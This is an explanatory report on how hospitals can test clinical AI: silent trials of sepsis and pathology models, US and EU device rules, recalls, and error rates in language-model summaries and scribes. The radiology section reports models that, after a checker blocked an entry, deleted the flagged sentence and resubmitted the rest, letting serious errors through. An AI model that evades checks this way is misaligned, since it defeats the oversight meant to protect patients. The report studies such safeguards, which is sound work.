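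**Missing inputs.** The software version that Dutta and colleagues tested treated a blank oxygen entry as "room air". If a nurse gives a patient oxygen but doesn't record it, the model scores the patient as if they were breathing without it. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, a study on predicting deaths in intensive care, reports that its software filled in missing values one way during training and another way in use. The mismatch changed the AUROC by 0.13 on one outside set of patients. The researchers had also linked two laboratory measurements to the wrong codes. Neither mistake produced an error message. A clinic can look for such faults by deleting one input at a time from a test record and checking how the score changes.

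*From prediction to practice* describes a hospital's test of a model that predicted which patients would miss an MRI appointment. The model's most useful input was the reason for the appointment, but the way staff recorded it changed. Between 2015 and 2019, they entered "None Given" for about 13% to 15% of appointments, compared with only 5% to 6% by the time the hospital acted on the predictions. The mix of scans also changed. The model was already weak, and its AUROC fell slightly, from 0.65 on past data to 0.61 on live data.

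Campanella and colleagues scanned the same 224 lung cancer slides on three brands of scanner. The EAGLE model's scores from two of the brands agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.94, but their correlation with the third was only about 0.83. The AUROC was nearly the same for each scanner, between 0.870 and 0.884, and the researchers called the model robust. These results support that claim for ranking slides. But if a laboratory uses a fixed score threshold to decide when to skip a test, changing scanners could move some slides across it. Rescanning a few hundred old slides on the new scanner and counting how many cross the threshold would show how serious the problem is.

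A good average can hide weak results for some groups of patients or samples. The sepsis model in Dutta and colleagues' study had an AUROC of 0.89 overall but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department, who accounted for 74% of the sepsis cases. About two-thirds of all visits were by people who went home from the emergency department. Very few of them had sepsis, and these easy cases probably raised the average. Similarly, EAGLE had an AUROC of 0.90 for samples from the original lung tumor but 0.75 for samples from sites where the cancer had spread.

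Checking subgroups helps only if they contain enough cases. Among 1,397 obstetric admissions in the sepsis study, only one patient had sepsis. The model's AUROC for that group was 0.80 under one definition of sepsis and 0.04 under another, but neither number is meaningful with so few cases. A hospital with a large maternity ward would have to gather more cases or keep the model off that ward.

A test of a model is only as reliable as the diagnoses used for comparison. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same visits and got 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases, with AUROCs of 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94 respectively. Imaging has the same problem. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) describes how experts disagree about which bone marrow cells are plasma cells, though the count helps decide whether a patient has multiple myeloma, a blood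 cancer. Using the experts' majority vote hides which cells were doubtful, so Gitau suggests that developers at least publish how often the experts agreed.

### The silent trial

In a silent trial, a model runs on live patient data, but the people giving care do not see its outputs. Staff compare its predictions with what happens to the patients. *STEP* (2026) lists practical questions that testers cannot answer from old records: whether the software can identify the right patients in real time, get the data it needs, run reliably and return an answer in time to act.

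Campanella and colleagues ran EAGLE silently from May to August 2024, using thresholds they had set on earlier slides. They limited the trial to primary lung tumors because the model was weak on others. On 197 samples it had an AUROC of 0.890, close to its earlier result, and its median turnaround time was 44 minutes. The results for the most and least cautious thresholds are below, beside the record of the rapid test alone on earlier patients.

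| | Rapid test alone | EAGLE, most cautious | EAGLE, least cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid tests avoided | None | 18% | 43% |
| Positive results that were correct | 98.8% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Negative results that were correct | 95.4% | 97.1% | 96.3% |

The researchers concluded that the combined process was no worse than the rapid test. The results suggest this, but with only 197 samples, the true share of correct negatives at the least cautious setting could be as low as 93%, which would be worse than the rapid test. The results also come from the hospital that developed the model. At a Swedish hospital, the model's AUROC on past slides was only 0.77.

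Dutta and colleagues' study was also a silent trial, but much larger. It covered 198,494 visits to nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system between March and August 2024, and the model scored every adult patient every 15 minutes. At the threshold of 9, about 42,000 visits would have set off an alert, and about 37,000 of those alerts would have been false, or about 25 false alarms per hospital per day. The median warning time was 3.4 hours. A hospital can use figures like these to decide whether it has enough staff to respond to the alerts before turning them on.

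The trial also tested whether the second version still depended on doctors' suspicions. Counting only predictions made before a doctor ordered antibiotics or blood cultures made little difference. Counting only those made before the first order for lactic acid, a blood test doctors often use when they suspect sepsis, lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. That drop is hard to reconcile with the paper's discussion, which reports no significant loss of performance before doctors recognized sepsis.

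A model's measured accuracy also depends on whether researchers evaluate it by patient or by prediction. Many studies give each patient one score, usually the highest of the stay. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the second version of Epic's sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.86 when researchers counted patients and 0.62 when they counted every prediction. A hospital should ask for both figures, because a nurse who receives an alert needs to know how often an alert at that moment is right.

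A silent trial has to run long enough to include enough people with the condition. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* notes that the length depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts. With 100 true cases, a hospital can measure a sensitivity of 80% to within about 8 percentage points. If the model assesses 1,000 patients a month and 2% have the condition, collecting those cases takes five months. The model must stay unchanged throughout, or the results will mix the performance of different versions. The team should also decide in advance what to do if the hidden output reveals something dangerous that the doctors have missed.

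A model's performance often drops when it is tested on new patient records. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, an AI system that searched clinical notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy did worse on 884 new notes than on old ones, partly because doctors' writing habits had changed. It is much better to find such a drop while the model's output is still hidden from clinicians.

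Silent trials vary widely in quality. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 of them. Nearly all reported measures such as the AUROC, but far fewer checked the model's outputs against what was true of the patients on site. There are no formal guidelines for silent trials. Melissa McCradden, one of the reviewers, wants the trials to become mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

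### Starting with limited use

Some faults appear only when people use the system. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Kenya, built a tool called AI Consult that checks clinicians' decisions during a visit. As *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) recounts, Penda began with an induction period in which staff watched clinicians at every clinic use the tool. They found that its advice was arriving too late because many clinicians were sending requests at once. Tests before the launch had missed this delay. Penda also adjusted the thresholds to avoid too many alerts.

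Penda kept running the tool silently for clinicians who did not have it, so that the two groups could be compared. A clinic that starts with one ward can do the same. It should also decide beforehand which results would lead it to stop using the model, and who has the authority to switch the model off.

An accurate model may still not help patients. In a before-and-after study that Dutta and colleagues cite, the odds of dying in the hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after a hospital introduced alerts from Epic's model. But staff who are looking harder for sepsis also find milder cases, and those patients are more likely to survive with or without an alert. A randomized trial would avoid that problem, but few devices have been tested in one. A study reported by HealthDay (2026) found that only 2.5% of 1,357 FDA-authorized AI devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only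 three had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness.

### Recalls of AI devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records and linked 60 of them (6.3%) to 182 recalls. Of those recalls, 43% came within a year of the device's authorization, about double the rate for all devices authorized through the same pathway.

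The 43% is a share of the recalls, and 96.6% of the devices had no recall in their first year. The researchers also counted each recall number separately for each device, so a single fault could add several recalls to the total. Still, 109 of the 182 recalls were for diagnostic or measurement errors, the kind most likely to be silent.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls*, an analysis of 903 devices, found a similar pattern. Neither study proves that testing prevents recalls, because companies that test carefully may also be more careful in other ways. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors push for faster launches. Another possible reason is that larger companies sell more units, which gives users more chances to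 find a fault.

### The TruDi reports

TruDi is a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that the system would use machine learning. Reuters found that the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before that, and of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events afterward. The later reports describe injuries to at least 10 people by November 2025. In most of these cases, the system had allegedly shown surgeons the wrong position for their instruments.

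Two patients who had strokes have sued, alleging that TruDi's AI contributed to their injuries. Acclarent denies the allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is no credible evidence of a causal connection between TruDi or its AI and any injury.

The reports do not show who is right. The FDA has not confirmed them, they may be incomplete, and the agency does not collect them to establish causes. The comparison also does not account for the number of operations in each period. If surgeons used TruDi far more after 2021, reports would have increased even with no change in the software. Better evidence would be the rate of position errors per operation under each version, and the device's logs from the disputed cases. The reports are still a good reason to investigate, because a wrong position on the screen would be a dangerous silent error. A hospital that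 uses such a system should ask which tests the maker repeated after adding the AI.

### What authorization requires in the United States

Nearly all AI devices reach the American market through 510(k) clearance, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. New types of low- or moderate-risk device can use the De Novo route, and the highest-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence. Lee and colleagues note that 510(k) clearance does not require prospective testing on people. A buyer should therefore read the FDA's public summary to see which patients, scanners and hospitals the company's tests included.

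Some decision support does not need authorization at all. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software from the device rules if it meets all of these conditions:

- It does not analyze medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests or monitoring equipment.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as patient records and treatment guidelines.
- It supports or advises a health professional, not a patient.
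- It lets the professional review the basis for its advice, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

A program that reminds doctors of a published guideline can usually qualify for exemption from the FDA's medical device rules, but a model that reads scans can't. Risk scores are harder to classify, because a doctor may see the inputs but be unable to judge how the model combined them. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance, saying it did not intend to enforce the device rules against some software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. For software outside the rules, the clinic's own test may be the only independent one.

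A company normally needs a new FDA clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which is awkward for models that improve with retraining. Since a 2022 change in the law, the company can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will test them and their risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without another application. The FDA finalized guidance on these plans at the end of 2024. TechTarget's *Public companies linked to 92% of AI medical device recalls* describes the guidance as non-binding recommendations meant to simplify approval.

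An approved plan lets a model change without a new FDA review, so a hospital's contract should require notice of every update and time to repeat the local test. Models that hospitals train themselves, such as Epic's second version, need the same test after each retraining.

### What Europe requires

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021, and it has no general exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can review. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally a medical device in class IIa or higher. For a device in these classes, the company needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organization that checks the company's quality system and technical documents. Some older products can stay on the market under transitional rules until 2027 or 2028. Software for laboratory tests comes under the In Vitro Diagnostic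 Regulation instead.

The company must also produce a clinical evaluation and keep collecting evidence after launch. For many kinds of software it can rely on existing data, so a European certificate, like an American clearance, does not prove that anyone has tested the model prospectively. The company generally has to go back to the notified body before making a change that could affect safety or performance.

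Hospitals may have duties of their own. In England, health service organizations prepare a safety case when they introduce predictive or imaging software. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a silent trial of chest X-ray software. The results went into the safety case and helped staff choose the software's settings.

The AI Act also requires high-risk systems to have well-documented training data and human oversight. Gitau notes that the Act requires high-quality data but does not define quality for cases where experts disagree about the right answer. The Act entered into force in 2024, but its high-risk duties for medical devices do not apply before August 2027, and the Commission's proposals could still change them. Until then, the Medical Device Regulation is the main law that a European hospital should ask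 a seller about.

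## Checking summaries and notes written by language models

Developers train language models on vast amounts of text to predict which word is likely to come next. Hospitals now use these models to draft visit notes, summarize long records and write discharge letters. A clinic can compare a sepsis model's score with what later happened to the patient, but a language model's summary can easily contain 60 separate facts, and if one is wrong, it reads as smoothly as the other 59.

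### What the model receives and how it writes

An AI scribe records a consultation, converts the speech to text and gives the text to a language model, which drafts the note. The model never receives anything that the microphone missed or that nobody said aloud.

A patient's record is usually too long for a language model to take in at once, so other software first chooses what to include. In *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel describe an assistant at a Brussels hospital that runs on the model Qwen3-235B. The software always supplies the patient's allergies, chronic conditions, medications and immunizations, with the date of each entry. It then adds at most 20 of the hospital's own documents, stopping at 50,000 characters. From other hospitals it takes only the ten most recent discharge letters, consultation notes and imaging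 reports. If an important letter falls outside those limits, the model answers without it, and a doctor could not tell from the answer's wording that the letter was missing.

Some tools leave whole kinds of data out of what they give the model. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool from Epic at a Dutch hospital in April 2025. The tool gave GPT-4o the patient's problem list and certain types of notes, so the model received laboratory results, vital signs and imaging findings only if somebody had mentioned them in a note.

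The model then writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. At each step it calculates which continuations are likely, given its instructions, the records and the text so far, and adds one of them. The Dutch hospital's version always took the most likely continuation. This makes the output more repeatable but not necessarily true, because a sentence that is very likely in a discharge letter can still be false for the patient concerned.

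### Four kinds of error

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran the same consultations through three commercial scribes and collected the mistakes. The first three examples below are theirs, and the fourth is invented.

| Error | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | The text contains something its source does not support | The patient's name was inaudible, and the note gave it as "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand |
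| Omission | The text lacks something important from the source | The doctor told the patient it was probably gastroenteritis, but the note had only the advice and no diagnosis |
| Wrong attribution | The text attaches a real fact to the wrong person, time or origin | A grandmother's cancer appeared as the mother's |
| Faithful copying | The source is wrong, and the text repeats it | An old note lists an allergy the patient does not have, and so does the new summary |

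Wrong attribution can be hard to spot because the fact itself is real. Two of the scribes included a physical examination in their notes of telephone calls, recording what the patient had described as if the doctor had observed it.

*Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) points out that information can be missing from a note because the model left it out or because it was never in the recording. A better model can fix only the first kind of omission.

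Comparing a text with its source can reveal the first three kinds of error but not the fourth, because in that case the text and the source agree.

### How one wrong allergy comes to look confirmed

In one of the simulated consultations, a patient with chest pain was asked about allergies, but the answer was inaudible on the recording. The scribe's note listed a definite allergy to aspirin, a drug that doctors give early when they suspect a heart attack. In a real clinic, this error could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin.

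A busy doctor signs the note, and a nurse copies the allergy into the patient's allergy list. Six months later, a language model summarizes the record and includes the allergy, as it should. The doctor pastes the summary into a referral to a heart clinic, which enters the allergy in its own system and repeats it in its reply. When another model prepares the next summary, the allergy appears in five documents in its input: the original note, the allergy list, the first summary, the referral and the heart clinic's letter. A doctor or a program that checks the new summary against the record will find the allergy confirmed by documents from two institutions.

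The five documents are one piece of evidence. Suppose 2% of patients are allergic to aspirin, and clinicians' notes list the allergy for 90% of the patients who have it and, by mistake, for 5% of those who don't. If one note lists it, the chance that the patient is allergic is about 27%. Three notes by clinicians who had each asked the patient independently would raise the chance to 99%, but three copies of the same note would leave it at 27%. Geneticists also mistake repetition for independent evidence when they count one patient twice because two papers describe him.

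Dates help only a little in checking allergy entries. The Brussels assistant supplies the date of each allergy so that the model can flag old entries as doubtful, but an entry copied from another system may show the date it was copied. It is better to find the earliest mention of the allergy and check whether it describes a reaction, such as a rash or trouble breathing. If it doesn't, someone should ask the patient.

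Language models can't be relied on to notice errors in a source. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, in which researchers gave nine language models real discharge notes with one false recommendation added. One note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus to drink cold milk, and several models treated this as ordinary medical advice. The hospital's announcement doesn't name the models or give their failure rates, so it is evidence that the weakness exists but not of how common it is in current models. A summary has to report what a patient was told, even if the advice was bad, but ideally it would attribute the advice to the note and flag it as doubtful.

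### What the 12% at Mount Sinai counts

At the end of August 2026, researchers posted an evaluation of a summary tool that Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, uses inside its Epic record system. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarized the results, but its title is easy to misread because the 12% is not a share of summaries or patients.

The researchers built an AI detector that split 671 summaries into 40,452 small factual claims and flagged 11.79% of them as hallucinations. On average, about seven of the roughly 60 claims in each summary were flagged. At least 12% of the summaries must contain a flagged claim, and the share is probably much higher.

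The detector can also be wrong. It disagreed with doctors on nine of the 295 claims in a test set. If it disagreed equally often in the full set, the true rate would be about 9% if all the disagreements were false alarms and about 15% if all were misses. The test set came from only five summaries, so even that range is rough. Yesil Science's account does not separate dangerous errors from trivial ones or name the language model behind the tool.

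The tool used an average of 5.8% of a patient's notes, which Yesil Science calls "cherry-picking". Hospital notes repeat each other a great deal, so the tool could have lost much less than 94% of the information. The repeatability results are harder to dismiss, because when the tool generated a summary twice, the two versions had the same meaning only 37.9% of the time. A clinic can easily generate a second version and compare the two to find doubtful statements, but this won't reveal an error that appears in both.

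### Stanford's own count

Stanford Medicine built ChatEHR, an assistant that lets staff ask questions about a patient's record. In *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) used an automated method to check 719 of its summaries from September to December 2025. They found an average of 0.73 hallucinations (claims with no support in the record) and 1.60 inaccuracies (claims that contradicted the record) per summary. Half of the summaries had no more than one such error. ChatEHR uses different models depending on the record's length, so these figures are for the whole system rather than one model.

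Stanford's 2.33 errors per summary can't safely be compared with Mount Sinai's seven, because each hospital used its own detector and the summaries may have differed in length. Neither count includes omissions.

During the pilot, Stanford's staff read through some of the errors. Most involved the order of events, numbers such as laboratory values, who had done what, or the purpose of a treatment plan. Users' ratings gave little warning of errors, because only about 5% of users rated any answers and two-thirds of their ratings were positive.

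### What is left after a doctor edits the draft

Hospitals usually respond to concerns about these errors by saying that a doctor reviews every draft. NYU Langone, another New York hospital group, tested what that review achieves. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors' summaries of 100 admissions from December 2023 with drafts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two models from 2023. Residents spent ten minutes on each patient's record and then had three minutes to improve each summary, without knowing whether a doctor or a model had written it. They changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the doctors' text.

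Senior doctors then compared the edited versions, also without knowing which was which. They found the AI versions more complete. They judged the doctors' version freer of false statements in 52 of 200 comparisons and the AI version in 19, and saw no difference in the other 129. Most of the 52 differences were slight.

Small and colleagues took the lighter editing as a sign that the AI drafts were better. That may be partly right, but a hurried reader also has less reason to pause over a polished draft, which is consistent with the false statements that survived editing. In Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, Small warned that AI "can convince clinicians that what it is putting in front of you is correct".

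Some of NYU's errors arose because the tool summarized each note, combined the results into daily summaries, and wrote the final text from those. This process often put events in the wrong order. Newer models can process much longer records and no longer need this workaround, so the NYU results are a poor guide to how often current tools make mistakes.

The Dutch study used a newer model, GPT-4o, and did not edit its output. Reviewers rated 292 pairs of summaries without knowing the source of each one. They found no significant difference in correctness, but the AI versions were less complete. Both reviewers said they would trust 95.5% of the doctors' summaries and 85.3% of the AI ones, and both rejected nine AI summaries. Mehri and colleagues note that the tool does not count as a medical device under European rules because it supports documentation, not diagnosis. A hospital therefore can't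 assume that a notified body has examined such a tool.

Stanford also ran a ten-week pilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Eleven hospital doctors received drafts by email overnight and could use, edit or ignore them. According to the medical reference service epocrates, the researchers concluded that the safety risk was minimal. This is encouraging, but the researchers relied on doctors' reports, which can include only the errors that doctors noticed.

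### AI scribes compared with people

Fox and colleagues' audit covers scribes that were on sale in the summer of 2026. The researchers used 142 consultations, including British recordings with actors as patients, American encounters and scenarios they wrote themselves. The products generated 565 draft notes in June and August. The researchers had no version numbers to record, so the dates are the only guide to which versions they tested.

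One AI model proposed possible errors, and two models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, tried to refute each important one. A third model settled disagreements. After this review, 31.3% of the notes still had at least one error. None of the products had access to a patient record, which would normally supply names and dates. Excluding invented identities and dates, 24.8% of the notes had an error. Two clinicians checked separate samples of the remaining errors. One confirmed 20 of 21, and the other confirmed 12 of 12.

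The result depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is. When the researchers gave the same model a lenient instruction instead of a strict one on a sample of the possible errors, the share it accepted as genuine rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. The share of sampled notes found to contain an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard. The clinicians judged all 13 of the rejected errors they saw to be genuine, which suggests that the strict standard undercounted, but they may have been inclined to agree with whatever the study showed them.

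Omissions made up 23% of the errors in this audit but 54% to 86% in the earlier ones that Fox and colleagues reviewed. The share of notes with omissions is more consistent. In a 2026 study by Taylor and colleagues, doctors found accidental omissions in 18% of their own AI-drafted notes, while Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes.

Studies that compare AI scribes with people mostly favor the people, though not by much. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison by Reddy and colleagues, in which 30 raters scored the notes of 11 AI scribes below those of 18 human note-takers on every measure of quality. In a 2025 study by a company that makes an AI scribe, 31% of the AI notes contained hallucinations, compared with 20% of doctors' notes, even though the company had an interest in its product doing well.

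Notes written by people also contain errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with the transcripts of the visits. Every note differed from its transcript in some way that mattered, with an average of 10.7 such differences per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. The test was very strict, because a good note leaves many things out on purpose. The result still shows that notes written by software should be compared with real notes under the same rules, not with an imaginary perfect note.

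Nearly all of these figures describe drafts. There is much less evidence about notes that a doctor has reviewed and signed, which are the ones other people act on.

### Links and fixed rules

After its pilot, NYU Langone linked every fact in a summary to the note it came from. The links make invented statements easier to catch, because a doctor can click one and find nothing in the note to support the statement. They don't help doctors catch omissions, because a missing fact has no link, or errors copied from a note, because the linked note contains the same error.

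Fixed rules work well when the correct value is recorded as data. Software can compare each dose in a note with the prescription, or block a summary that mentions the left kidney when the scan report mentions only the right. In one consultation in the scribe audit, the doctor told the patient to take up to two 500 mg tablets of paracetamol four times a day, or 4,000 mg, but the note listed 500 mg four times a day, or 2,000 mg. A rule that compared the note with the prescription would have caught this error, but one that only looked for dangerous doses would have missed it because 2,000 mg is a safe amount.

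Keeping the model away from numbers altogether can be simpler. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a tool in Taiwan that sometimes produced an average body temperature nobody had recorded. The developers tightened the instructions and had nurses review each note, but still considered the risk unacceptable. The system now displays vital signs directly from the record.

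### Rules and a second model in radiology

In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) measured how much rules and a second model each help. In October 2026 they had six language models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, write entries in a simulated radiology record, such as a note of who had been told about a finding. In 43 of the 91 test cases, one outside document contained a plausible false statement. For example, a transfer letter put a collapsed lung on the wrong side.

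Each model worked through every case with ordinary access controls only, then with 11 added rules, and then with those rules plus a checker, a smaller model called Gemma-4-31B. The rules tested, for example, whether a cited report existed and was current. The checker looked for contradictions and for claims stated with more certainty than the sources justified.

| | Access controls only | With rules | With rules and a second model |
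|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a high-severity error | 19.4% | 16.7% | 13.2% |
| Entries or other actions blocked | None | 196 | 595 |
| Blocks that were justified | – | 36% | 32% |

The two safeguards together prevented about a third of the serious errors. The drop from the rules alone was small enough to be chance, but adding the second model led to a further drop that probably wasn't. The researchers did not test the second model without the rules, so it is unclear whether it would have done as well alone.

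About two-thirds of the blocks stopped something correct. This did little harm in the simulation because the model could revise its entry and try again, but in a hospital a person would have to deal with some of those blocks. In 24% of the runs with a justified block, a serious error still got through, sometimes because the model removed the sentence that had triggered the block and resubmitted the rest.

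With both safeguards on, 17.4% of the runs that contained a plausible false document still ended in a serious error. The models had usually opened the false document, and 58% of their serious false statements cited it as the source. A doctor who followed the link would have found a letter containing the same mistake. Using Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the checker for two of the models did not reduce their errors, which suggests that a more capable checker is not enough when false evidence looks sound.

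The choice of model mattered more than the safeguards. With access controls only, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made serious errors in 7.3% of runs and GLM-5.3 in 27.1%. Another Claude model helped draft the scenarios, which may have given Sonnet an advantage. All the cases were synthetic and in German, so the percentages are useful for comparing safeguards but not for predicting a hospital's error rate.

### Why a second model misses omissions

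Omissions are hard to catch because the note contains no statement for a checker to look up in the source. Fox and colleagues took accurate notes and either removed a fact or added or altered one. They then counted how often a checking model scored the changed note lower than the original, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing. Across eight designs, the checkers scored the changed note lower 79% to 94% of the time when a fact was added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when one was removed.

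Having the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped more than rewording the instructions, which made little difference. The more sensitive version of this method flagged 36.9% of the notes that had omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the intact ones. If 15% of a clinic's notes had an omission, this version would flag about 108 of every 1,000 notes, and about half of those flags would be right. It would miss 95 of the 150 notes with an omission. These rates come from test notes and would change on real ones, so a clinic would have to measure them again.

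Both versions failed when the note mentioned the missing fact elsewhere. For instance, the conclusion might refer to an examination finding that the examination section omits.

### When a good score means nothing

A company that sells an automatic checker may advertise its F-score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are right. The genetic laboratories' assessment used the same measure. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, show how misleading an F-score can be. They used pairs of notes that were identical except for one sentence, which was wrong in one note and right in the other. A checker gets a pair right only if it flags the note with the error and passes the correct one.

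A program that answers "error" every time finds all the errors, and half of its flags are right:

F-score = 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67

The program gets this respectable-looking score without telling the two notes in any pair apart. The table compares it with a coin toss and two of the 15 models in the study. The F-scores for the two models are calculated from their average results, assuming equal numbers of wrong and correct notes.

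| Checker | Wrong notes flagged | Correct notes passed | F-score | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "error" | 100% | 0% | 0.67 | 0% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 25% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 94.2% | 7.2% | 0.66 | 4.6% |
| Qwen 3-32B | 69.4% | 51.4% | 0.64 | 28.0% |

Gemma has a slightly higher F-score than Qwen but does far worse than random guessing on pairs. Thirteen of the 15 models did worse than chance to some degree. They often located the relevant sentence but couldn't classify it correctly as right or wrong.

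Models can also be biased toward answering "no error". UltraMedical 70B flagged only 20% of the Chinese notes, although half of them contained an error. This bias is just as easy to miss, because when errors are rare, a model that always answers "no error" is nearly always right. A model's bias can also change with the language. Qwen 3-8B flagged 36% of the Chinese notes and 69% of the Japanese ones, a much bigger gap than the share of wrong notes in each set could explain.

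The 15 models were fairly small models that a hospital could run on its own computers, and most are from older generations. On one test set, GPT-5 mini, from August 2025, got 42.3% of the pairs right, compared with 24.3% for the best of the 15. Current leading models may well do better. The F-score has the same flaw whichever model a company uses, so a buyer should ask for the results on pairs.

A clinic can also make its own pairs to use as positive controls. Staff copy 50 accurate notes and change a dose, a side of the body or an allergy in each copy. They should delete a fact from each note in another set of copies, because the published pairs contained only altered sentences and a checker that catches those may not catch omissions.

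### Sampling by people

A person who has the recording or the full record can find every discrepancy between it and the note or summary, and can sometimes recognize that the source is wrong. This takes so long that a clinic can check only a sample. If 2% of notes contain a serious error, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of including none of them. With a sample of 150, the chance falls to about 5%.

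The order of work matters for people as well as for software. A reviewer who reads the finished note first will tend to check what it says rather than look for what it omits. It is better to listen to the recording and write down the facts the next doctor will need before opening the note. This is impossible if the scribe's software has already deleted the recording, so before the first sample is due, the clinic should agree with the seller on how long recordings are kept.

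Reviewers also need written rules about what counts as an error. At NYU Langone, two senior doctors who compared the same pair of summaries gave exactly the same rating only 26% to 47% of the time, depending on the question. Without such rules, a clinic's measured error rate could fall from 30% to 20% just because a more lenient reviewer did the checking.

Part of the sample should be random, because only that part gives an overall error rate. The rest can focus on notes where mistakes are most likely or most dangerous. Based on the scribe audit, good places to start are allergies and medications, which formed its largest group of errors, and telephone consultations that have an examination section.

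## Arranging human review so that it catches errors

Clinicians sign off many automated results before anyone acts on them, and a hospital can easily treat the signature as proof that someone has checked. AHRQ, a US government agency that studies health care quality, points out that this safeguard relies on people reviewing results effectively and consistently, which they don't always do. A doctor who sees only a score and a button marked "accept" has nothing to check the score against. Review is a safeguard only if the reviewer has evidence to compare the result with, time to look at it and the freedom to overrule the software.

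### What a review has to achieve

Suppose a system makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases. A reviewer who catches 80% of them misses 10, while one who usually defers to the system and catches 40% misses 30. Both sign all 1,000 results, so the clinic can't tell from the signatures which kind of reviewer it has.

Reviewers can also overrule the system when it is right. If a reviewer wrongly changes 2% of the 950 correct results, that adds 19 errors.

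| Review | System errors left | Correct results made wrong | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Catches 80%, wrongly changes 2% | 10 | 19 | 29 |
| Catches 40%, wrongly changes 2% | 30 | 19 | 49 |
| Catches 80%, wrongly changes 5% | 10 | 48 | 58 |

A reviewer who catches 40% of the errors and wrongly changes 2% of the correct results does almost no good. One who catches 80% of the errors but wrongly changes 5% of the correct results does more harm than good, at least if every error is equally serious. Some errors are usually more serious than others, though, and a clinic may accept several unnecessary repeat scans to avoid one missed cancer.

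As the system becomes more accurate, it gets harder for a reviewer to reduce the total number of errors. If the system makes only 5 errors in 1,000 cases, a reviewer who catches 80% of them and wrongly changes 2% of the correct results fixes 4 errors and adds about 20.

Automation bias makes reviewers miss more errors, and under-reliance, the tendency to reject or ignore correct advice, creates new ones. A clinic therefore needs to know both how often reviewers catch errors and how often they reject correct results.

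### Why two checks are weaker than they look

A clinic might add a second reviewer who also catches 80% of errors. If the two reviewers' misses were independent, the second would catch 8 of the 10 errors the first missed, leaving 2.

But some errors are harder to spot than others. Suppose 40 of the 50 errors are easy, and each reviewer catches 95% of those. The other 10 are hard, and each reviewer catches 20% of them. Each reviewer still catches 40 of the 50 errors, or 80%, but together they miss between 6 and 7, nearly all of them hard ones. That is more than three times as many as the simple multiplication gives.

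The same thing happens when a doctor and a model check each other. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, October 2026) illustrates this with an invented hospital that compares its clinicians with a model on 1,000 cases.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

The clinicians are wrong in 95 cases (9.5%) and the model in 75 (7.5%). If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 7 cases:

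1,000 × 0.095 × 0.075 = 7.1

In the example, the doctor and the model are both wrong in 15 cases, about twice as many. These cases matter most for silent errors, because when they reach the same wrong answer, their agreement looks like confirmation.

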